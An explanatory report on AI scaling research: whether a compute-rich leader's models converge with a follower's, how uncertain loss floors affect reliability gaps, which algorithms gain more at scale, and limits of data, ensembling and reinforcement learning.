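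Their other test avoids exams altogether. An ideal observer reads human text one token at a time and checks how much probability each model had given to the token that came next. The observer stops on being 95% sure which model predicts better. The expected number of tokens is:

N = 2.65 ÷ (difference in loss)

Gundlach and colleagues point to the rising token count as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. In the worked example, though, the count rises from 13 tokens at the peak to only 30 in year ten, so an ideal observer could still easily tell the models apart from a sentence or two. Real readers would need far more text because they can't see the models' probabilities. The paper accounts for this with a slowdown factor, and a factor of 100 would turn 30 tokens into 3,000. Specialised text would reduce the number, because models differ more there than in a random sample.

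The paper attributes convergence to human text being a fixed target. Only so many skills help to predict it, and larger models use their extra capacity to learn rarer and rarer ones. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data change the target, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds in those cases, which now make up a large part of the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

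The second exception is competition, where a small gap in skill can produce a large gap in results. A sprinter who is 1% faster wins nearly every race, and a slightly stronger player can steer a game into positions that the opponent handles badly. Returns may still diminish once both sides approach perfect play, but few contests outside board games have a known perfect strategy.

### Which measures converge

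The authors of *Meek Models* have since narrowed its conclusion. With two new lead authors, they set out to find which measures of ability the argument holds for. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider two developers whose effective compute grows by factors a and b a year, with b larger than a. They call a measure P "meek" if, whatever the two factors are,

P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t grows

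and "mighty" if it is not. The measure must never fall when compute rises, which is a mild requirement, since a developer can throw away a model that turns out worse than the last one.

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, subject to a technical condition on how smoothly it grows. The logarithm of the leader's compute grows as t·log b and the follower's as t·log a, so the ratio of the two logarithms approaches a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference. At the growth rates in the worked example, the gap in a measure equal to log log C would settle at about 0.66.

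Between 10^20 and 10^31 FLOP, log log C rises only from 3.8 to 4.3. Hardly anything of practical interest grows that slowly, so in practice the question is whether the measure has a ceiling.

| Measure | Effect of more compute | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Falls towards a floor | Closes |
| Score on a fixed exam | Rises towards 100% | Closes |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Rises towards 100% | Closes |
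| Orders of magnitude of reliability | Rises with log C | Widens |
| Playing strength in a game | Rises as a power of C | Widens |
| Length of task a model can complete | Rises as a power of C | Widens |

The lower half of the table largely restates the upper half in other units. For reliability, suppose an answer needs T tokens and the model has to get each one right. Fogelson and colleagues approximate the chance of a correct answer as e^(−LT), where L is the loss above the floor. When L is small, the error rate is about L·T, so it falls in proportion to the loss, as a power of compute C. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in it (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) rises without limit, in proportion to log C.

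In year ten of the worked example, the follower makes about seven times as many errors as the leader. That difference could matter a great deal to a hospital but very little to someone drafting emails. The gap in reliability can keep widening forever, but only slowly, and only while the gap in spending widens very fast. At an exponent of 0.155, cutting errors to a tenth, which adds one nine of reliability, takes about 2.8 million times the compute.

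The same error rate also limits the length of task a model can complete. If each step fails with probability ε, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. That is 69 steps for a follower that fails on 1% of them, and about 500 for a leader with a seventh of that error rate. METR's time horizon similarly measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has roughly doubled every seven months.

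Fogelson and colleagues use that trend to show both outcomes at once. They start a leader and a follower at GPT-4's level in March 2023, then freeze the follower's budget. Using newer growth rates, in which hardware improves by a factor of 1.36 a year and the leader's investment grows by a factor of 3.0, the follower moves along the same trend at 55% of the leader's speed. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks in 2026 at about 34 percentage points and falls to one point by the start of 2035. On that date the leader's time horizon would be 121,000 hours, or about sixty years of full-time work, and the follower's would be 217 hours. They call these curves stylised estimates and do not offer them as forecasts. The leader's projected horizon is far longer than any METR has measured.

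In games too, the value of more compute depends on the opponent. Researchers have found in several board games that a player's Elo rating rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so strength rises as a power of compute. Extra strength stopped mattering against human chess champions long ago, since a cheap phone can now beat them, but it still decides matches between chess engines. Similarly, a follower's product may be good enough for every customer and still lose whenever it competes directly with the leader's.

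These results concern the very long run. The gap in a measure with a ceiling first widens, and it can keep widening for years before it narrows. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secret algorithms would slow the follower, but argue that convergence still occurs as long as some progress is shared. It can be slow, however. In the illustration with private algorithms, where hardware is the only shared progress, the wait is 43 years. They treat algorithms that help more at larger scale as equivalent to faster growth in the leader's spending. This is right in the limit, where an exponential difference between developers no longer affects a bounded measure, but until then such algorithms make the gap larger.

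### What a lead earns

How much a lead is worth to a developer depends on what customers pay for. If they pay for a score that has a ceiling, heavier spending gives the leader an advantage that disappears as rivals catch up. If they pay for something open-ended, such as the ability to complete ever longer tasks, the spending preserves the advantage. For this reason, Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a singularly important measure of AI capability. They don't classify it as capped or open-ended, because nobody has established how revenue rises with compute.

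Some rewards depend only on rank. A government that awards one contract to the best model pays the leader everything and the follower nothing, even if their models are nearly equal. The meek and mighty categories don't cover this case, since the payment depends on both developers' models. The leader could keep earning all the revenue even as the models converged on every measure of quality. Most contests involve some luck, however, so the developers' chances of winning approach an even split as their models become equal.

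A company with more compute can also earn more by running more copies of its model. If two companies have equally good models, but one has enough chips to run a thousand copies and the other has enough for a hundred million, the second can do far more work, and no scaling law for loss limits how much. Fogelson and colleagues leave the question of volume to future research because they consider it an economic one and expect the answer to vary by industry. Omitting it seriously weakens any argument that developers would become equal if their models converged in quality.

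Revenue also limits how long the leader can increase its budget as the equation requires. At 3.57-fold annual growth, a budget of $1,000 in year zero becomes $113 trillion in year twenty, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. Investment growth has to slow long before then. If the leader's compute stops growing relative to the follower's, the difference in nines stops widening. Convergence could itself stop that relative growth, since a leader that earns little from its extra spending has no reason to keep increasing it.

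### Why the unknown floor matters

The loss floor cancels out of the gap equation, so the gap in loss closes whatever the floor is. The argument about reliability does require knowing the floor, because the error rate depends on how far the loss is above it.

In year ten of the worked example, the follower's total loss is 1.802 and the leader's is 1.714. If the floor is 1.70, the follower makes seven times as many errors as the leader. With the same losses, it makes 2.4 times as many if the floor is 1.65, and more than twenty times as many if the floor is 1.71. Nobody can measure the floor directly, yet a shift of a few hundredths determines whether the leader is slightly better or far better. The uncertainty is greatest when both models are close to the floor, which is when the argument for convergence is supposed to apply.

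Estimates of the floor are much less precise than that. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same results. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193. The Farseer formula, which lets the exponents change with model size, gave a floor of practically zero. Both fitted well, with average errors of 1.03% and 0.82%.

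They then trained three models with more compute than any in the original set. The best of these reached a loss of 0.2538. Farseer, the formula with almost no floor, had predicted 0.2535, which was closer than Chinchilla's 0.2623. If Farseer is right, a leader could still remove nearly all of the remaining loss. If the Chinchilla floor is right, a leader could remove only another 0.035, so a follower that stayed at 0.2538 would never be further behind than that.

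Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero. In a finite collection of code, almost every long passage occurs only once, so only one token follows it. That makes the next token predictable in code the model has trained on, but not in new code. The better fit is stronger evidence than this argument, but it comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier.

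The range is narrower for ordinary text, but still wide enough to matter. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) fitted the losses of 77 publicly available models on web pages from August 2026, allowing for a floor anywhere between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model with a loss of 0.40 would then have between 0.066 and 0.140 left to remove, a twofold uncertainty. OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own data either.

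The floor may not be the same for both developers. *Meek Models* treats it as a constant of the text, but *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding passage gets longer, at a rate that depends on the text and not on the model. On similar grounds, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that extra context, such as a customer's own documents, lowers and a part that nothing lowers. More parameters and more training data affect neither part.

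A leader that can give its models much longer contexts, or that has information its rivals lack, would therefore have a lower loss floor than they do. The two values of L0 would no longer cancel in the gap equation, so the follower could remove all the loss above its own floor and still be behind by the difference between the two floors.

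## Pretraining experiments: which algorithms gain from scale

The convergence result assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute for a developer with $1,000 as for one with $336 million. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which shares three authors with *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training models of many sizes with old and new methods. They found that most of the changes they tested save little compute at any size, but two save far more in large runs than in small ones, which undercuts the assumption.

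*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared about 230 models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To explain that fall, Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known inventions of those years in small models, but the total gain was only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts (2-fold), better datasets (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) raises the total to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

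### Transformers against LSTMs

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a standard design for language models before the Transformer. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token in its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on C4, a public collection of web text, using Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size. According to Epoch AI, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which were already several generations old.

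For each design, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted the scaling law.

| Design | Scaling exponent | Cut in loss above the floor from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |

The modern Transformer's exponent is well below Chinchilla's 0.155, but another study that used the same tokenizer found values between 0.092 and 0.106. The difference between the designs is what matters here. Because the Transformer's exponent is 1.39 times the LSTM's, its compute-equivalent gain rises in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The gain is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, which a modern Transformer reaches with roughly 10^15 FLOP, and 29-fold towards the top of the tested range. Forethought quotes slightly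 different numbers from the paper's first version: 6-fold near 10^15 FLOP, 28-fold near 10^17, and an extrapolated 91-fold at the compute used to train the first Transformer.

The comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers spent years learning to train large Transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did try adding a second layer, which made the LSTM worse at every size. But they also point to the precedent of SGD, a simple optimizer that researchers long believed was far worse than Adam for training Transformers, until careful tuning closed most of the gap.

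### The Chinchilla correction

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided extra compute between a bigger network and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended raising the number of parameters as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times the text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate, roughly threefold each for ten times the compute.

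Gundlach and colleagues trained nothing to measure this gain. They took Chinchilla's fitted law as correct and calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule would waste. Their formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla's rule over Kaplan's |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 18 |
| 10^25 | 46 |

Kaplan's rule wastes no compute at around 10^19 FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, suggests that this is partly why the correction took so long. The mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and finding it took many expensive runs. This supports the view that some discoveries need scale. But once DeepMind had published the corrected rule, anyone could apply it without paying for those runs.

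### Small changes that don't multiply

Most of the other changes improve parts of the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measured their effects by replacing one part at a time with an older version in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Rotary encoding, which represents each token's position, gave a gain of 44%. SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 17%. Moving a normalisation step to the start of each block gave 87%, and changing how the learning rate falls during training gave less than 5%.

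A Transformer with four of its parts reverted to 2017 style needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, far less than the 3.55 times it would have needed if the gains from single swaps multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues compare the single swaps to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform even worse than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits, so such a test exaggerates how much engines have improved.

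The 1.33 comes from the fitted scaling laws, while the individual training curves give 2.7, according to a footnote. Both estimates of the combined gain are below 3.55, but the shortfall could be small. Even a small shortfall affects how much a laboratory's secrets are worth. If a developer had a dozen private methods, each worth 20% when tested alone, its combined gain would be ninefold if the gains multiplied, but the actual gain is probably smaller.

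*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar split between modest improvements that work at any scale and large ones that need scale. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested changes on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to run the Transformer's central calculation, together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The team cites gains of 10- to 50-fold or more for methods that depend on scale, chiefly the Transformer, and Josephson guesses that such methods account for about 99% of the total historical gain.

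The number makes the evidence for that guess look stronger than it is. The team tested at only one size and relied on published work to decide which methods depend on scale. Its 3.5-fold gain also isn't comparable with the 1.33 above, because FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations. One of its examples, multi-query attention, shows another way a method can need scale. It saves almost no training compute (its gain in FLOP is about 1), but it reduces the memory a model uses, which hardly mattered for the small models of 2019 and became important as models grew.

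### How one old invention can look like steady progress

When loss above the floor is plotted against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, each design appears as a straight line sloping down to the right. The horizontal distance between the Transformer's line and the LSTM's shows the compute-equivalent gain. The Transformer's line is steeper, so the gain grows with compute. If the lines were parallel, the gain would be the same at every scale.

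Suppose every developer switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then stopped inventing new algorithms, but kept buying more chips each year. They would move right along the Transformer's line, and if their compute grew by a constant factor each year, so would the gap to the LSTM's line. Someone who compared each year's best model with the methods of 2017 would measure exponential algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms hadn't changed since 2018.

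In a numerical example, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models and assume that the method gives a constant 2-fold gain over an ordinary Transformer. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold. Rapid progress relative to a fixed starting point therefore doesn't guarantee further progress over today's methods.

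Most statistical estimates of algorithmic progress can't show whether an algorithm's gain grows with compute, because they assume the gain is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) states this assumption and leaves the alternative for later work. Ho and colleagues estimated a constant 7.2-fold gain from the Transformer (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all progress in logarithmic terms. If the gain instead grows with compute, the Transformer's share rises to 72%.

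### Why the totals disagree

Different versions and summaries of *On the Origin* give totals that differ more than sixfold.

| Source | End point | Total gain | Share from the two scale-dependent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, November 2025 | 2025, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 21,400 | 91% |
| ICML conference abstract, 2026 | 2023 | 6,930 | close to 90% |
| Latest version | 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360 | 88% |

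The totals differ partly because they end in different years. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version by the research group MIT FutureTech, extrapolates to the largest runs of 2025, where scale-dependent gains are bigger. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and the latest version both stop at 2023, so the fall from 6,930 to 3,360 comes from revised estimates. The first total is close to the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues but covers two more years. Over the same years, the latest total is smaller than theirs by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the remaining gap.

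The latest total is the product of three factors: 352 for the move from the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for Chinchilla's correction and 2.6 for everything else. Because the factors multiply, the percentages in the table are shares of the logarithm of the total. The remaining inventions are still valuable despite their small share, since a 2.6-fold saving would cut the cost of a $100 million training run by more than $60 million.

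All the totals rest on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs ended below 10^17 FLOP, and the latest total applies at more than 100,000 times that much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper figure is higher than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated, while the lower one would leave a factor of about 45 unexplained. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows across the range they cover, but weak evidence of how large it is at the frontier.

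### Mixture-of-experts models

The latest version counts mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold gain, a figure taken from earlier studies. The gain probably isn't constant, and 2-fold is probably too low for large runs.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, in which every parameter works on every token, at budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain in compute efficiency over dense models was larger when a smaller share of the experts ran for each token, and for any given design it rose with compute. For a design that runs 3.1% of its experts at a time, their fitted law predicts a gain of just over sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. The law also implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 26%.

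They then built a model to this design, with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were used for each token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, with less than a seventh of the compute. This single comparison confirms the predicted gain at one size but can't confirm how fast the gain grows.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the advantage widens with model size and training budget, but estimates of its size differ widely. Forethought takes a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP from their work, while the law of Tian and colleagues gives between 4 and 5. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes theoretical conditions under which the effect would be weaker, because adding experts mostly changes the constant in the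 scaling law and leaves the exponent alone. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study that found diminishing returns beyond 256 experts.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains why older comparisons of mixture-of-experts and dense models found gains of about 2-fold. A mixture-of-experts model needs more training tokens per active parameter than a dense model does, so a researcher who trains both with the same number of tokens per active parameter will miss much of the gain. The commenter reads a January 2025 study as showing a 3-fold gain when one parameter in eight is active, provided the model gets three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. By the same reading, the gain is 6-fold when one in thirty-two is active, provided the model gets six times as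 many.

Very small tests can lead a laboratory to reject a useful method. Nearly every leading developer now uses mixture-of-experts models, but in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), those with 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models when trained on the amount of text that Chinchilla's rule recommends. They did better than dense models when trained on 20 times as much text for the smaller size and 5 times as much for the larger. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the shorter runs used about 10^16 to 5 × 10^16 FLOP and the longer ones about 2.4 × 10^17.

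### Can outsiders find a better exponent?

Such gains seem to be rare. Better optimizers usually move the whole curve without changing its slope. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* compared several optimizers and found almost identical exponents at large scale, between 0.029 and 0.030. Muon's gain is about 1.4 at every size.

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (September 2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found a design change that does steepen the curve. They start training with a shallow network and add layers partway through, so that the later stages get the most depth. They tuned every design separately for each size, and they suspect that earlier studies missed the effect because those studies didn't. The gain over a standard Transformer was 1.55-fold at 10^20 FLOP. A model with 7.4 billion parameters,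 trained with eight times as much compute as any run used in the fit, matched the predicted curve. The gain at that scale was 1.8-fold, and they project 2.7-fold at 10^25 FLOP.

The authors work at New York University and Q Labs, a small company. At the *Meek Models* price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, their largest run would cost about $12,000. If the projection holds, researchers can find a scale-dependent method with a tiny fraction of frontier compute by measuring slopes carefully. This weakens the claim that only the richest developers can find such methods, though the projection extends almost four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

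Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the scaling exponents of the old and modern Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, as negligible. If the difference is real, the modern Transformer's gain over the old one would grow by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, the same rate that Chen and colleagues project for their new design. From 10^15 to 10^22 FLOP, the gain would double. Small changes to the Transformer may therefore have been worth more to large developers than the latest total allows.

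### Data filtering

Filtering may help smaller developers more than larger ones. Most developers remove low-quality pages from their training text, and a good filter saves a lot of compute in a small run. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied the effect of filtering when compute is abundant. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, applied five filters, and trained models of several sizes on each version until the loss stopped improving or their compute ran out.

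For models with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered datasets stayed ahead of the unfiltered one. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. Mohri and colleagues also added pages with the words in random order, which mostly lowered the larger models' final loss.

This is probably because filters discard text. The strictest one kept 2.1% of the tokens, so a long training run had to repeat the same pages many times, and a model learns less from each repetition. A developer with little compute finishes training before repeating the pages that often. The gain from filtering therefore falls as compute rises, and it drops below 1 once the developer has enough compute to need the discarded text.

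Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole of Common Crawl would reach that point near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining run. Until then, the best filter loosens as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how quickly. The share of text worth keeping rose with compute, C, as C^0.25 in one collection and C^0.14 in another. At 10^23 FLOP, it was best to keep the top 30% of the first and the top 10% of the second. A follower with less compute that stole its leader's filter would therefore get one too loose for its own budget.

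### Who gains from a published method

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from algorithms. They estimate that a developer that kept training at 10^16 FLOP might have seen only a 20-fold gain from algorithms in about a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. In the first version of their paper, holding compute at 10^18 FLOP reduced the total algorithmic gain from 21,400-fold to 155-fold. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from switching to the Transformer, which a developer can do only once.

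This matters for *Meek Models*, which assumes that the algorithms available to a follower with a fixed budget improve 2.8-fold every year. At the opposite extreme, everyone would already have the Transformer and there would be no new algorithms. The follower's compute would then grow 1.4-fold a year from better hardware, while the leader's would grow fivefold. With the same starting point as before, the gap in loss peaks at 0.44 after 8 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. In year ten it is still 0.43, compared with 0.09 when algorithms improve for both. Even without any secrecy, the gap is almost as large as when the leader keeps all its methods secret.

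The truth is probably somewhere between the two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines nanochat, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold fall. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Its guess is that better data contributed 8-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold and better use of the chips 2.5-fold. So small developers make progress at a fixed budget, but more slowly than 2.8-fold a year.

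Against its nearest rivals, the leader gains much less from scale dependence.

| Method | Gain over the older method | Change in the gain when compute rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.9 near 10^15 FLOP | Multiplied by 2.4 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 18 at 10^24 FLOP | Multiplied by 2.6 |
| Mixture-of-experts (Tian and colleagues) | About 7 at 10^22 FLOP | Multiplied by 1.26 |
| Growing the model during training | 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | Multiplied by 1.1 |
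| Muon | 1.4 | Roughly unchanged |

The first two rows have the steepest growth, but the comparison is with methods that serious developers abandoned years ago. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both use the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, the follower still needs a tenfold increase to catch up. The same would be true if both used LSTMs. The steeper slope means that the leader gains more from its extra compute, since ten times the compute now removes 19% of the loss above the floor, up from 14%.

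Mixture-of-experts is a better guide to current competition. Under the law of Tian and colleagues, a leader with ten times its follower's compute gains only 26% more from the method. A university with a millionth of the leader's compute gets about a quarter of the leader's gain. Methods like this therefore give large developers a much bigger advantage over everyone else than over one another.

DeepSeek shows how much a follower can do with algorithms that gain from scale. According to Josephson, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek made up for much of the difference with a mixture-of-experts design and other methods that work best at scale. Export controls limited its supply of chips, but it still had enough to benefit from those methods.

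A new method whose advantage grew with scale as steeply as the Transformer's would favour the leader much more, at least until followers had both the method and the compute to use it. The experiments can't show whether such a method exists, and Forethought's picture of new pools depends on the answer.

### Loss, tasks and unpublished methods

Researchers measured all these gains mainly in pretraining loss, which is only a loose guide to how well a model does useful work. Gundlach and colleagues also left out data experiments and everything after pretraining. They cite an estimate that reasoning improved early models about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, but at a much higher cost per answer. If the gains from reinforcement learning rise more steeply with scale, as some experiments in the next section suggest, pretraining results will understate what compute-rich developers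 gain.

The short texts in the experiments may also matter. The Transformers processed 128 tokens at a time, while current models handle hundreds of thousands. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2020 study also found a better exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs, and attributed it to the Transformers' ability to use long passages. A Transformer limited to 128 tokens can't benefit much from that ability, so its advantage at the frontier may be larger than the fitted lines imply. But the LSTMs were trained on stretches of only 32 tokens, which may have made their results worse than necessary.

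The largest gap in the evidence is what laboratories don't publish. *On the Origin* covers only public inventions, and none after 2023. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study that combined mixture-of-experts with looped layers, which a model runs through several times, and found a gain that grows with compute. The study's design and data were proprietary, so outsiders can't reproduce the method.

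## Experiments on the limits of data, reinforcement learning and inference

Most of the pretraining experiments above let the supply of text grow with compute. A developer that runs short of text can repeat or rewrite it. It can also spend compute on reinforcement learning or on inference (running the finished model), for instance by letting the model reason longer before it answers. The returns to each of these may saturate at a different point. A follower can overcome some of these limits by spending more, but others require a better method.

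### When text runs short

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. To study where that leads, they fixed the text at 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute.

The usual response to a shortage of training text is to train a bigger model and go through the text several times. Models trained this way soon overfitted, meaning they learned the training text too closely and got worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

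Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, did much better. Weight decay discourages overfitting by pulling a network's parameters towards zero during training. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and with that setting, loss kept falling as the models grew. Ensembling trains several models separately and averages their predictions.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Perplexity |
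|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 | 43 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 | 31 |
| Ever larger ensembles of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | 26 |
| Ever larger ensembles of ever larger models | 3.17 | 24 |

The first loss was measured, while the others are asymptotes, the values that the fitted curves approach as the models or ensembles become infinitely large. Each method therefore saturated at a different loss on the same text. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss in the last row, and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble that the team trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. A single small model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so users needn't run a whole ensemble.

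Later work has added to these gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that hiding random input words during part of training was worth having 1.3 times as much text, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on only 100 million tokens.

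A hard limit on text would favour followers, because the leader would reach it first. Xu and colleagues also found that the penalty for scarce text grows with model size. But weight decay and ensembles let a developer use compute in place of text, so these methods mostly help whoever has the most compute.

Ensembles need a great deal of compute. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tested an earlier recipe on 100 million tokens and found that its loss fell to 3.35 near 10^19 FLOP, then rose. With better settings and ensembles, they reached 3.27 at the same budget and less than 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP. By their rule of thumb, a second model is worth training once compute exceeds 14,000 · U^1.9, where U is the number of tokens. That threshold is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens. For ten trillion tokens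 it would be about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, seventy times the compute of a 10^27 FLOP training run. The second figure is very rough, because the rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, but it suggests that ensembles aren't yet worth training on general web text, even for the leader.

Specialised text is scarcer, so the same methods may already be useful there. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with other researchers' settings.

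A developer can also have a model rewrite its text, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much fresh text repetition and paraphrases can replace. However much of either a developer adds, a collection of D tokens never counts for more than

D · (1 + R*)

R* shrinks as models and collections grow. According to their fit, repetition adds the equivalent of at most four more collections for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.6 for one with 70 billion, at 20 tokens per parameter. They trained no model larger than 600 million parameters, so the figure for 70 billion is an extrapolation. They also project that paraphrasing stops helping once models reach 7 billion parameters.

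*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) suggests that projection is too pessimistic. The team trained a model with 22 billion parameters, which did better when 32% of its text was rewritten. But the rewriting model had learned from code and mathematics that the new model never saw, so the rewrites may have passed on outside knowledge. In a stricter test, they fixed the text at 5 billion tokens and used a rewriting model of the same size as the new one, trained on the same text. On the original text alone, a model with 3 billion parameters got worse after three passes. With rewrites included, it beat the best run on the original text, and so did every smaller model they tried.

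### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can grade more than it needs text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to measure its returns. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had held back. After an early phase, it followed an S-shaped curve:

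R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

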